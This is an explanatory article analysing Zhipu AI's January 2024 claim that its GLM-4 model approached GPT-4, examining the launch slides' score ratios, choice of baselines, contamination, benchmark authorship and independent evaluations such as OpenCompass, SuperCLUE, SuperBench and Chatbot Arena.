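# Zhipu AI's January 2024 claim that GLM-4 approached GPT-4

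## What Zhipu announced on 16 January 2024

On 16 January 2024 the Beijing company Zhipu AI launched GLM-4, a large language model, which is a program that learns from a vast body of text to answer questions and write text. *Chinese startup Zhipu AI unveils a new large language model* (Ma, 2024), a China Daily report, says that the company's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described GLM-4 as approaching the capabilities of GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released ten months earlier. The slides from the event, Zhipu AI's *智谱AI技术开放日* ("Zhipu AI Technology Open Day"), list GLM-4's test scores next to GPT-4's and give each GLM-4 score as a percentage of GPT-4's. Most of the percentages are 90 or higher, hence the shorthand "90% of GPT-4".

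### The company

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two computer science professors there, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, founded it in 2019, and Zhang, a Tsinghua alumnus, became its chief executive. According to Turing Post (2024), the company first built knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things) and began investing in large models in 2020. Money was short at first, and a local science park let the team use an office rent-free for three months.

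Zhipu was no longer short of money by the time it launched GLM-4. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Launches Domestic Large Model GLM-4 to Rival OpenAI*, published two days after the event, lists Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaomi and Sequoia among the investors and reports that the company raised over 2.5 billion yuan (about $350 million) in 2023. The company has called itself Z.ai abroad since July 2025, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026.

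GLM stands for General Language Model. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Zhipu's technical report of June 2024, describes the models that led to GLM-4. The first large one was GLM-130B, released in August 2022 and named for its 130 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. Zhipu aimed to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and an outside evaluation called HELM found that November that GLM-130B did so on various measures. Zhipu then trained the model to hold conversations. The result, ChatGLM, went online on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, according to the timeline in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (Dong, 2023).

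Zhipu released ChatGLM-6B alongside it, a much smaller version that anyone could download and run on a consumer graphics card. Second and third generations followed in June and October 2023. The small models improved quickly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25%, the first generation scored 25.2 and the base version of the third scored 61.4. Zhipu announced GLM-4 less than three months after ChatGLM3.

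### GPT-4 and its versions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that takes in text and images and produces text. The model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or the details of its training.

By January 2024 "GPT-4" was the name of several models. Developers tell them apart by the month and day in their labels:

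- GPT-4 (0314) is the original of March 2023.
- GPT-4 (0613) is the update of June 2023.
- GPT-4 Turbo (1106) is a stronger model that OpenAI released in November 2023, ten weeks before Zhipu's event.

OpenAI's chat website, ChatGPT, also offered a version of GPT-4 that could browse the web, run code and draw pictures. Zhipu calls this version "GPT-4 All Tools".

So a claim to be close to GPT-4 could refer to a ten-month-old model or a ten-week-old one. Zhipu mostly used the older models for its percentages, though GPT-4 Turbo appears on some of the slides.

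### The launch

Zhipu called its event DevDay, the name OpenAI had used for its own developer conference the previous November. The resemblance was deliberate. One of the slides pairs OpenAI's products with Zhipu's: ChatGPT with ChatGLM, the image generator DALL·E with CogView, the programming model Codex with CodeGeeX, and GPT-4 with GLM-4.

GLM-4 could take in 128,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 300 pages of text, at once. This limit, called the context window, was the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. To show that the model could use the whole window, Zhipu ran the "needle in a haystack" test, in which the tester hides a fact in a long text and asks the model to find it. Zhipu reported perfect recall at every length up to the limit.

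The second big feature was All Tools. Given a complex request, the model plans a series of steps. If it can't complete them alone, it calls a web browser, a Python interpreter or the image generator CogView3, then uses the results to continue. In one demonstration, the user asked for recent figures on world GDP and a line chart with the years of decline in red. The model searched the web, took the figures for 2007 to 2022 from a data site, and wrote and ran the code that drew the chart.

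Users could also build custom assistants, called "GLMs", by describing in a few sentences what they wanted, and share them through an agent centre. The AI news site Maginative pointed out that this essentially copied OpenAI's custom GPTs and the GPT Store, which had opened the week before.

People could use GLM-4 in two ways. Developers could reach it through an API, an interface that lets their own programs send text to Zhipu's servers and receive the answer. Everyone else could use GLM-4 All Tools on Zhipu's website or in its mobile app. Zhipu did not release the weights, the file of trained parameters that would let others run the model on their own machines. Tang (2024), in *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, lists GLM-4 as "not open-sourced, but available through API". This was a change from GLM-130B and the small ChatGLM models, and it meant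 that anyone who wanted to check the scores had to do it through Zhipu's own service. (Zhipu did announce a fund for open-source developers on the same occasion, with a thousand AI chip cards and 10 million yuan in cash, as Ma reported.)

### The scores

The main slide covers six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. The score on all six is the percentage of correct answers. The number of worked examples included before each question ranged from none on HumanEval to ten on HellaSwag.

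| Benchmark | What it asks | GLM-4 | GPT-4 | Ratio on the slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from exams in 57 subjects | 81.5 | 86.4 | 94% |
| GSM8K | Word problems from grade-school mathematics | 87.6 | 92.0 | 95% |
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 47.9 | 52.9 | 91% |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks, many of them in reasoning, from a larger collection | 82.3 | 83.1 | 99% |
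| HellaSwag | Choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene | 85.4 | 95.3 | 90% |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions, which a program then tests | 72.0 | 67.0 | 100% |

The last ratio understates Zhipu's result, since 72.0 is 107% of 67.0. Somebody may have capped it at 100%, but other slides have ratios well above that.

Zhipu did not run GPT-4 on these tests. Four of the six GPT-4 scores appear in OpenAI's report. The MATH and BBH scores are not in that report's benchmark table and presumably come from Google's Gemini report, which the slide also credits. Zeng and colleagues later labelled all of these GPT-4 scores except HellaSwag's as GPT-4 (0314), the original March 2023 version. The slide also lists Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model at the time. GLM-4 scored lower than Gemini Ultra on all six tests, and Zhipu printed no ratio for that comparison.

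GLM-4 did worst on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as ending an email with a particular sentence. Zhipu used the English original and a Chinese translation, and scored each by whole prompts, where the model has to satisfy every instruction in a request, and by single instructions. In English, GLM-4 reached 85% of GPT-4's score by prompt and 89% by instruction. In Chinese, it reached 88% and 89.9%. The GPT-4 in this comparison seems to have been the June update, since its scores are within a tenth of a point of those that Zeng and colleagues give for GPT-4 (0613).

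GLM-4 outscored GPT-4 on AlignBench, which has 683 open-ended requests in Chinese and uses GPT-4 to grade the replies. GLM-4's overall score was 7.88 against 7.53, or 105% of GPT-4's score. Relative to GPT-4, it did best in Chinese understanding, at 116%, and worst in logical reasoning, at 95%. On LongBench, which tests work with long documents, GLM-4 scored 81.1 against GPT-4's 71.2, or 114%. Zhipu's researchers had helped to develop both tests. The slides also show GPT-4 Turbo ahead of GLM-4 on both, with 8.01 on AlignBench and 82.7 on LongBench. They don't give GLM-4's scores as percentages of Turbo's, but both are about 98%.

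Zhipu compared its image model, CogView3, with OpenAI's DALL·E 3 on eight criteria, including fidelity to the request, lighting and safety. CogView3's scores were 91% to 99% of DALL·E 3's. Turing Post later wrote that CogView3 "substantially outperforms" DALL·E 3, but Zhipu's results had shown it scoring lower.

GLM-4's tool-use scores ranged from 98% to 116% of GPT-4's. On mathematics problems, using a Python interpreter, it came within two points of GPT-4 All Tools on GSM8K and MATH and matched it on Math23K. It was better at finding information on the web, with 78.1% accuracy compared with 67.1%. Zhipu also tested function calling, where the model has to choose the right external software and fill in its inputs correctly. GLM-4 scored 103% of GPT-4 Turbo's result in Chinese and 98% in English. Tang showed the same tool-use figures again at ICLR.

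The slides contain 36 ratios, of which 33 are at least 90% as printed. The three exceptions are all on IFEval. Only 26 of the ratios use a model labelled GPT-4 as the baseline for comparison; eight use DALL·E 3 and two use GPT-4 Turbo. Eleven of the 36 come from AlignBench, counting its categories and totals. "Mostly 90% or more" is a fair description of the ratios, but whether they measure how close two models are is a separate question.

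### What Zhipu said, and what others said it said

Zhang's claim was less specific than the slides. In Ma's account, he said GLM-4 was "approaching the capabilities of GPT-4", without giving a figure. Maginative reports him saying that it was approaching GPT-4's level on language benchmarks and was roughly 60% more powerful than its predecessor. It's unclear what the 60% measures, and nobody can recompute it from the slides because they have no scores for ChatGLM3. The figure also doesn't measure how close GLM-4 came to GPT-4.

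Some reporters made the claim stronger. Maginative wrote of "near parity" in overall capabilities, and TMTPost wrote that, according to the company, GLM-4's performance "parallels GPT-4". But in the same TMTPost article, Zhang conceded that Chinese models were still catching up with OpenAI's, mainly because they had started later.

The boldest version of the claim comes from a reviewer who writes as toyama nao on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu and tested GLM-4 on the day of its release. *Large model Hengping series* (toyama nao, 2024) reported that the presenters claimed overall capabilities close to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with some abilities beyond it. That would be a much bigger claim than approaching GPT-4, because Turbo was the better model. The report is second-hand, and its English wording comes from a machine translation. It isn't implausible, though, because the slides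 on AlignBench, long documents and function calling all put GLM-4 near Turbo. The slide with the six academic benchmarks leaves Turbo out.

No source shows anyone at Zhipu saying "90%" aloud. The figure doesn't appear in the three press reports or toyama nao's review. *Zhipu GLM*, the abstract of Zhang's talk at ICLR that year, mentions significant improvements over the previous generation but gives no percentage of GPT-4. Someone may have said it on stage, since little of the Chinese press coverage from launch week is easy to find now. On the available evidence, "90% of GPT-4" is a summary of Zhipu's slides, and only "approaching" can be attributed to Zhang. At the end of May 2024, Turing Post described Zhang as sure that the company would be on a par with GPT-4 by the end of the year, which suggests he didn't think it had reached that level in January.

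## What "90% of GPT-4" measured

Each percentage on Zhipu's slides is a score ratio, which is GLM-4's score on a test divided by a baseline model's score. On MMLU, for example, 81.5 divided by 86.4 is 94%. The arithmetic is correct except for the HumanEval figure. A score ratio of 94% doesn't mean that GLM-4 could do 94% of what GPT-4 could, although "94% of GPT-4" sounds that way. Using a different version of GPT-4 as the baseline can lower the ratio by 15 points or more, and a model with a ratio of 90% can make three times as many mistakes as the baseline.

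### Changing the baseline

OpenAI's best model in January 2024 was GPT-4 Turbo (1106), but Zhipu's slide of academic tests has ratios to the older GPT-4 only. Zeng and colleagues published Turbo's scores in June 2024, in the same table as those of GLM-4 (0116), the version from the launch, and GLM-4 (0520), the update from May. They left out HellaSwag and added GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Their scores give these ratios:

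| Benchmark | GPT-4 Turbo (1106) score | GLM-4 (0116) as % of GPT-4 | GLM-4 (0116) as % of Turbo (1106) | GLM-4 (0520) as % of Turbo (1106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.7 | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| GSM8K | 95.7 | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| MATH | 64.3 | 91% | 74% | 95% |
| BBH | 88.3 | 99% | 93% | 96% |
| GPQA | 42.5 | 100% | 84% | 94% |
| HumanEval | 83.7 | 107% | 86% | 94% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, the January model's average ratio falls from 98% to 88%, and three of its six ratios are below 90%. Its MMLU ratio rises, because Turbo scored slightly lower on that test than the original GPT-4. So "90%" was roughly right for exam questions and grade-school mathematics, even against OpenAI's newest model at the time, but clearly wrong for competition mathematics.

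The choice of baseline also explains why GLM-4's 105% on AlignBench and 114% on LongBench shrink to 98% against Turbo. The older GPT-4 was at a disadvantage on long documents because it could take in at most 32,000 tokens. The slide carries the label "32K", presumably for this reason, next to a test labelled 128K. *LongAlign* (Bai, Lv et al., 2024), a paper by Tsinghua and Zhipu researchers from the same month, cut the middle out of any document too long for a model and found that models with windows of 32,000 tokens or fewer tended to do badly. If Zhipu did the same for its slide, part of the 114% reflects the limit on GPT-4's window.

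On IFEval, the instruction-following test, GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same as the June 2023 GPT-4, so GLM-4's four ratios stay between 85% and 90% whichever model is the baseline.

The label GPT-4 (0314) for the academic slide's baseline is uncertain. The text of Zeng and colleagues' report calls it 0613 in one place and 0603, presumably a misprint, in another. The MATH and BBH scores come from Google's *Gemini* (2023), which measured them through OpenAI's API in November 2023, when the June update was already out. That paper also lists a lower MATH score for GPT-4, 50.3, from a different team. With that score as the baseline, GLM-4 would have reached 95% instead of 91%, so differences of a few points in these percentages are noise.

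By May 2024, GLM-4 had nearly caught up with the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, as the last column shows. Its prompt-level score on the English version of IFEval rose from 67.7 in January to 83.7 in May, ahead of Turbo's 79.1. Zeng and colleagues call the May version "slightly better" than the January one, which understates the improvement. But OpenAI had released a newer GPT-4 Turbo in April, and GLM-4 (0520) reached only 84% of that model's score on MATH and 81% on GPQA.

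### Counting the mistakes

On HellaSwag, where Zhipu reported that GLM-4 reached 90% of GPT-4's score, GLM-4 got 14.6% of the questions wrong, about three times GPT-4's 4.7%. On GSM8K, GLM-4 reached 95% of GPT-4's score and 92% of GPT-4 Turbo's, but made 1.6 times as many mistakes as GPT-4 and 2.9 times as many as Turbo. People who rely on a model for work may care more about the error ratios than the score ratios, since they have to find and fix every mistake.

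Error ratios get very large near the top of a scale, where a few questions with wrong answer keys can account for much of the remaining error. They also make the gap on MATH look small: GLM-4 made only 1.5 times as many mistakes as Turbo there, though it solved a quarter fewer problems. The difference in points is often more useful than either ratio. GLM-4 was 9.9 points behind GPT-4 on HellaSwag and 5.0 points behind on MATH, yet the percentages on the slide are almost the same.

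Multiple-choice tests add another distortion, because a model earns points by guessing. HellaSwag offers four endings for each scene, so random picks score about 25, which is already 26% of GPT-4's score. The usual correction subtracts the guessing score and rescales what is left:

corrected score = 100 × (score − 25) / (100 − 25)

Correcting for random guessing lowers GLM-4's score from 85.4 to 80.5 and GPT-4's from 95.3 to 93.7, so the ratio drops from 90% to 86%. On MMLU, the same correction only lowers the ratio from 94% to 92%. The correction matters most on hard tests. GPT-4 scored 35.7 on GPQA, so random guessing would get 70% of GPT-4's score. After the correction, GLM-4's GPQA score falls from 84% of GPT-4 Turbo's to 61%.

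In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3.5, the generation before GPT-4, scored 85.5 on HellaSwag. That was a tenth of a point more than GLM-4, so GPT-3.5 was also "90% of GPT-4" on this test. Other tests separate GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 much better. GPT-3.5 got 81% of GPT-4's score on MMLU, 72% on HumanEval and 62% on GSM8K, and GLM-4 scored far higher than GPT-3.5 on all three.

HellaSwag may be a poor measure of common sense. Google's researchers gave Gemini Ultra a hundred extra training steps on web extracts that correspond to HellaSwag's training set, and it scored 96.0 with one worked example in the prompt, compared with its official score of 87.8 with ten. GLM-4's result might therefore depend more on which web pages Zhipu had collected than on the model's common sense.

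### Who wrote the tests

Twelve of the ratios on the slides are above 100%, and ten of those come from AlignBench and LongBench, the two benchmarks that Zhipu's researchers had helped develop with colleagues at Tsinghua.

*AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) took its requests from an unnamed online chat service and from problems that researchers wrote. GPT-4 drafted a reference answer to each request, and people corrected it. GPT-4 (0613), which was also one of the models tested, then graded each reply from 1 to 10, with the reference answer fixed at 8.

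This arrangement probably didn't help Zhipu. Model judges may score their own replies higher, a bias that Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and here it would favour GPT-4. The team also used an earlier ChatGLM and two other chatbots to discard the easier half of the requests, so requests that ChatGLM handled well were more likely to be removed. The overall score gives half its weight to the two reasoning categories, which have only 204 of the 683 requests and where GLM-4 was weaker. With equal weight for all eight categories, GLM-4's score would have been about 107% of GPT-4's instead of 105%.

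Liu and colleagues compared the judge's marks with human ratings of 3,200 answers from eight models. The judge's average mark for each model had a correlation of 0.998 with the human average. On individual requests the correlation was only 0.64, and when people preferred one of two answers, the judge agreed about 75% of the time. The eight models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4, so the 0.998 correlation doesn't show that the judge can detect a lead as small as GLM-4's, which was a third of a point.

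A team that writes a test knows what kinds of requests it contains, and can tune its models for them without training on the questions themselves. There's no evidence that Zhipu did this deliberately. Other developers have found the test useful. Liu and colleagues list Qwen and DeepSeek among its users, and *COIG-P* (2025), a paper on Chinese training data, uses it as the main benchmark, with the newer GPT-4o as judge.

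Almost every model scored lower after the team revised the test. Version 1.1 has better reference answers, with web sources for the knowledge questions. Zeng and colleagues give GLM-4 (0116) 7.66, GPT-4 (0613) 7.46 and GPT-4 Turbo (1106) 7.90. The January model's score fell from 105% to 103% of GPT-4's and from 98% to 97% of Turbo's. Scores in single categories changed much more. Role play fell from 114% to 98% of GPT-4's score and mathematics from 101% to 95%, while logical reasoning rose from 95% to 100%. GLM-4 kept its small overall lead over GPT-4 in Chinese, but the category figures on the slide are not very reliable. The May version of GLM-4 scored 8.00, the same as OpenAI's April 2024 Turbo.

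For long documents, Zeng and colleagues used LongBench-Chat, a test that Bai and colleagues had introduced, with 50 questions (40 in English and 10 in Chinese) about texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. GPT-4 grades the replies here too. It is given the question, a human-written answer and some graded examples, but not the long text. Its marks still agreed with people's about as well as people's marks agreed with each other. In English, GLM-4 (0520) scored 87.3 and GPT-4 Turbo (1106) scored 87.2. In Chinese, GLM-4 scored 84.0, against 71.4 for the 1106 Turbo and 82.1 for the April Turbo. The Chinese scores come from only ten questions, if the test hadn't grown since January.

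### Questions the models had seen before

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, are in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer it should have worked out. HKU Business School's *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* ("Evaluation of AI large language models in a Chinese-language context", January 2024) explains that exam questions are easy to find online, so they slip into the text developers collect, and people overestimate the models as a result.

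GPT-4's own scores have this problem. OpenAI found about a quarter of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data, although GPT-4 still scored 65.6 on the other problems, compared with 67.0 on the full set. OpenAI deliberately included parts of the GSM8K and MATH training sets. It also included portions of BIG-bench by accident, so it left that benchmark out of its report. Google tested GPT-4 on BBH, a subset of BIG-bench, and Zhipu used Google's result, so GPT-4's 83.1 may be too high and GLM-4's 99% too low.

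Zeng and colleagues report no such check for GLM-4. The nearest evidence is about its small predecessor, ChatGLM3-6B. *Skywork* (2023), a technical report on another Chinese model, includes a leakage test based on loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The report compares each model's loss on GSM8K's test questions, its training questions, and similar questions written by GPT-4. A model trained on none of them should have about the same loss on all three.

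ChatGLM3-6B had a loss of 0.99 on both the test questions and the lookalikes, so there was no sign that it had seen the test. Its loss on the training questions was 0.78, which suggests that Zhipu had trained it on those or on something similar. The gap between test and training losses was nearly three times as large for Alibaba's Qwen-14B, and Meta's Llama 2 had no gap.

Training on a benchmark's training questions can raise a score without making the model better in general, though it isn't cheating and OpenAI did it too. The Skywork team trained an early version of its own model on a billion tokens of material similar to the tests. The model improved from 6.9 to 40.7 on GSM8K but got worse at predicting ordinary web text. GLM-4 is harder to check because doing so requires the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and Zhipu kept the weights private.

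Zeng and colleagues noted that several teams had found problems from HumanEval in training data, which made its results "relatively less trustful than before". So they added *NaturalCodeBench* (2024), a set of 402 Python and Java problems that Zhipu and Tsinghua researchers had picked from real requests to online coding services. *NaturalCodeBench* tested 39 models and found that models with similar HumanEval scores could perform very differently on its problems.

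The May version of GLM-4 scored 78.5 on HumanEval, or 117% of GPT-4's published score, but on NaturalCodeBench it scored 47.1 against 52.8 for GPT-4 (0613), or 89%. The January version did worse on HumanEval. It isn't in the NaturalCodeBench table, but it would probably have scored lower there too.

Contamination may not be the main reason for the difference. OpenAI measured GPT-4's HumanEval score of 67.0 on the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, so that baseline may have been low. GPT-4 Turbo (1106), which beats the original GPT-4 by almost 17 points on HumanEval, scored 51.5 on NaturalCodeBench, slightly less than GPT-4 (0613). HumanEval seems to exaggerate differences in both directions, which makes GLM-4's 86% of Turbo's score about as doubtful as its 107% of GPT-4's.

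### In Zhipu's defence

Zhipu's method was normal for the time. A month earlier, Google had also taken several of GPT-4's scores from OpenAI's report, and its main table of text benchmarks had no column for GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's published scores were the ones everybody knew, and using them let a company avoid the suspicion that it had tested a rival's model badly. Others had also used ratios. Google gave the scores of its smallest Gemini models as fractions of a larger one's, and the 2023 announcement of Vicuna, an open chatbot, had "90%* ChatGPT quality" in its title.

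Zhipu also printed the raw scores beside the ratios, so anyone could check the ratios, and included IFEval, the benchmark where GLM-4 did worst. In Ma's account, Zhang said GLM-4 was approaching GPT-4 and didn't mention Turbo.

The missing Turbo scores on the academic slide are harder to defend. Zhipu's researchers had already run GPT-4 Turbo on AlignBench, long documents and function calling, so they could have run it on MATH as well. They published the comparison five months later, in a table that lists two versions of GPT-4 Turbo above GLM-4 (0116). They also added a coding test of their own, on which GLM-4 scored lower than GPT-4.

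## What outside testers found

Four outside tests included GLM-4 between January and April 2024, and all placed it among the best Chinese models. The three run by institutions also ranked leading foreign models above it overall. In the fourth, a private test by the reviewer toyama nao, GLM-4 came close to GPT-4 on hard logic questions, with some help from Python. None of the testers is known to have published a figure that would confirm or refute the "90% of GPT-4" claim.

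### What makes a test independent

A test of GLM-4 is independent if nobody with a stake in GLM-4 runs it, writes the questions or grades the answers. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk that the model was trained on them, but outsiders then can't check them for mistakes and have to trust whoever wrote them.

Even a neutral tester can favor one model, for instance by wording prompts in a way that suits it. Five months before Zhipu launched GLM-4, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) complained in *CLEVA*, a paper on testing Chinese models, that testers' prompts followed no common standard, so nobody could compare the results. They also named contamination and the lack of a thorough Chinese benchmark as major problems.

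### The overall gap

The Shanghai AI Laboratory released OpenCompass 2.0, a new version of its testing system, two weeks after Zhipu's launch. GPT-4 Turbo scored 61.8 out of 100. The Yicai journalist Liu (2024) reported in *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* that GLM-4, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 scored just below it. Liu doesn't give the Chinese models' scores, so the gap can't be calculated from the article.

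Chen Kai, a scientist at the lab, warned that the small difference didn't mean the Chinese models had the same abilities as GPT-4 Turbo. Chen said they were close to it in knowledge and language but had a long way to go in reasoning. An overall score can hide a large gap in one category. If reasoning were one of five equally weighted categories, a model that trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 15 points in reasoning and matched it in the other four would be only 3 points behind overall.

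Lin Dahua, another scientist at the lab who co-wrote *CLEVA*, said the reasoning gap mattered because a model that gets its sums wrong when analysing a company's accounts isn't fit for serious business use. He saw little harm in a chatbot talking nonsense in casual conversation.

The lab competes with Zhipu. *Assessing Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese Contexts*, a later study from HKU Business School, lists it as the developer of the InternLM models. The lab therefore has some reason to judge GLM-4 harshly, but Chen and Lin were criticising Chinese models in general.

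A bigger problem is that outsiders knew little about how the ranking worked. In *CompassBench 介绍* ("Introduction to CompassBench"), OpenCompass promised to publish its marking rules and sample questions from July 2024 onwards, too late for anyone checking the January results. The August 2024 version marked knowledge and mathematics objectively but used "subjective evaluation" for language and reasoning. If the January version did the same, the reasoning gap that worried Chen depended partly on a grader's judgement.

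SuperCLUE, which the Chinese benchmark group CLUE developed with researchers at Westlake University, gives a better idea of the size of the gap. For the April 2024 edition, the team tested 32 models on 2,194 questions, on subjects from coding and logic to role play and safety. GPT-4 Turbo beat Ernie Bot 4.0 and Baichuan3, apparently the best of the Chinese models, by more than 4 points, according to *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter, ChinAI.

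Ding's summary puts GLM-4 in a "first tier" of Chinese models but doesn't give its score. Table.Media's *Chinese AI companies quickly become better at language processing* (2024) covers the February edition and doesn't give the score either, but it ranks GPT-4 first with Ernie close behind. If Ernie and Baichuan3 were the best Chinese models in April, GLM-4 was also more than 4 points behind GPT-4 Turbo.

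The Chinese developer SenseTime soon publicised some SuperCLUE scores to promote its model, SenseChat V5. A Taiwanese technology site repeated them in *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好* ("Chinese testing body claims a Chinese model has officially overtaken GPT-4 Turbo, with better Chinese"). GPT-4 Turbo (0125), nine days newer than GLM-4, scored 79.13. If this was the version that led in April, the best Chinese models scored at most about 75, or 95% of its score.

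GPT-4 scored 75.32 on OpenAI's website and about 4 points higher through the API. A Chinese model that scored 75 was therefore about level with the website version but behind the API version.

Luck probably doesn't explain a 4-point lead. If the 2,194 questions were marked right or wrong, the choice of questions would typically move a score near 80% by about 1 point. SuperCLUE's marks run from 1 to 5, so this is only a rough guide. The grading is a bigger concern, because one of the four language models that did it, GPT-4 Turbo, was also being tested. The SuperCLUE team reviewed the judges' marks on 100 random questions and put their average reliability at 93.8%.

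Question format can matter far more than any of this. For the first version of the benchmark, described in *SuperCLUE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) wrote each single-turn question in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. ChatGLM-130B, a predecessor of GLM-4, got 81% of GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice form. On the open-ended form, scored by how often a model's answer beats or ties with ChatGPT's, it got 54%. With follow-up questions, it got 32%.

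These are different kinds of score, and guessing props up the multiple-choice one, as it does on MMLU and HellaSwag.

GPT-4 Turbo didn't lead SuperCLUE for long. SenseChat V5 scored 80.03, although its coding was far behind GPT-4's. South China Morning Post's *Chinese start-up Baichuan debuts AI assistant powered by upgraded LLM* reports that Baichuan then said its new model, Baichuan 4, ranked above both GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. These results probably reflect both very fast improvement by Chinese developers and their having learned how to do well on this particular benchmark.

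### Logic questions and Python

GLM-4's most favourable reasoning result comes from the smallest test. toyama nao, an independent developer of audio games, tested Chinese models every month in 2023 with a private set of questions. For 2024, toyama nao changed the word order and some of the numbers to stop models from passing from memory. The review connects this problem with Tencent's Hunyuan 1.5.

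The basic questions cover skills such as translation, calculation and reading comprehension. A model loses a point for each fault, such as a wrong answer, garbled text or an ignored instruction. GLM-4 did better than any other Chinese model, and was clearly more accurate than Alibaba's Tongyi 2.1 had been in December. ChatGLM3, three months older, had scored below GPT-3.5. When toyama nao put half of the questions to GLM-4 in English, it did no worse.

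Seventeen harder questions tested long chains of reasoning. Each has one correct answer and is worth 10 points, with partial credit on some. toyama nao gives this set only to GPT-4 and its supposed rivals, plus GPT-3.5 for comparison. GLM-4 performed "at a level close to GPT-4" on these questions.

With 17 questions, "close" is weak evidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right. The standard error of its score, which is the typical error from having so few questions, is

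√(0.6 × 0.4 / 17) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. Partial credit reduces this a little, and so does giving both models the same questions. Even so, a test this small can't reliably tell a model that is 90% as good as GPT-4 from one that is equally good.

GLM-4 also solved some of the logic questions by writing and running Python code. toyama nao accepted these answers because they were right, but expected GLM-4 to feel weaker than GPT-4 on problems where programming doesn't help. The review doesn't cover whether GPT-4 could also run Python in these tests, as it could on ChatGPT.

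Counting answers produced with Python gives a fair result for people who used GLM-4 All Tools on Zhipu's website, where Python was part of the product. But it overstates the ability of the language model by itself, which most of the tests on Zhipu's academic slide were supposed to measure.

GLM-4 answered every image recognition question the same way as its predecessor, so toyama nao concluded that Zhipu hadn't updated that part of the system yet. Reading images was one of GPT-4's main features, so on launch day the claim that GLM-4 approached GPT-4 applied only to text.

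### SuperBench and its ties to Zhipu

SuperBench is a set of tests from a Tsinghua University research centre and the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory. The March 2024 edition covered 14 models. Le reported in *Baidu and Zhipu AI’s large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings* that Ernie Bot 4.0 and GLM-4 did best among the Chinese models. Foreign models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 led in several areas, including understanding text, coding and following human instructions. The researchers saw "obvious gaps" between Chinese and top foreign models in coding and in operating in real-world environments.

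GLM-4 came second to Ernie in SuperBench's Chinese comprehension section, 0.41 points behind, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The GPT-4 models were more than a point behind Ernie, so GLM-4 beat them by over half a point. This agrees with Zhipu's slides, where Chinese understanding was GLM-4's best category on AlignBench, but it may not be independent evidence. SuperBench probably tested this with AlignBench, which Zhipu's researchers had helped to write. Huanqiu's article gives scores for "Chinese reasoning" and "Chinese language", which are also the two halves of AlignBench.

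Foreign models were not ahead in every category. Ernie tied with Claude 3 for first place in mathematics, and the GPT-4 models came fourth and fifth. Dao Insights' *Far ahead* notes that Ernie was only 0.03 points behind GPT-4 in following human instructions. Neither Huanqiu nor Dao Insights gives GLM-4's score in mathematics or coding. Both articles are mainly about Baidu's success, and Dao Insights' starts from Baidu's own announcement.

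SuperBench was not independent of Zhipu. The Tsinghua centre's director, Tang Jie, had co-founded the company. Tsinghua University announced his appointment, and Huang Minlie's as a deputy director, in *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center*, which also mentioned that a Zhipu representative spoke at the opening ceremony. Tang and Huang both co-wrote GLM-4's technical report with Zeng and colleagues. Tang's 2024 talk *GLM* lists the centre as an affiliation on its title slide, presents the GLM models as the team's own work and thanks Zhipu for its contributions.

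Tang, the head of the centre that ran the test, had a direct interest in GLM-4, one of the 14 models tested. There's no sign that anyone tampered with the results, and GLM-4 didn't win. The finding of "obvious gaps" in coding is more believable because Tang had no reason to want it. The results that favour GLM-4 need support from other tests. OpenCompass and SuperCLUE also ranked it high among Chinese models, but its lead over GPT-4 in Chinese lacks such support, since SuperCLUE also tests models in Chinese and had GPT-4 Turbo clearly ahead.

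### Votes by users

Chatbot Arena, a website from the research group LMSYS, has no fixed questions. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMSYS then uses a statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, to turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

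chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A tie counts as half a win. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 drew on more than 130,000 votes. The last two columns of this table follow from its ratings:

| Model | Rating | Expected wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Rating as % of GPT-4 Turbo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1217 | – | 100% |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 1201 | 48% | 99% |
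| GPT-4 (0613) | 1153 | 41% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 1112 | 35% | 91% |
| Vicuna-33B | 1093 | 33% | 90% |

Vicuna-33B, a small open model, had a rating 90% as high as GPT-4 Turbo's, yet voters would have preferred GPT-4 Turbo about two times out of three. Percentages of a rating are meaningless because predictions of voters' preferences depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 to every rating would push all the percentages towards 100% without changing any prediction.

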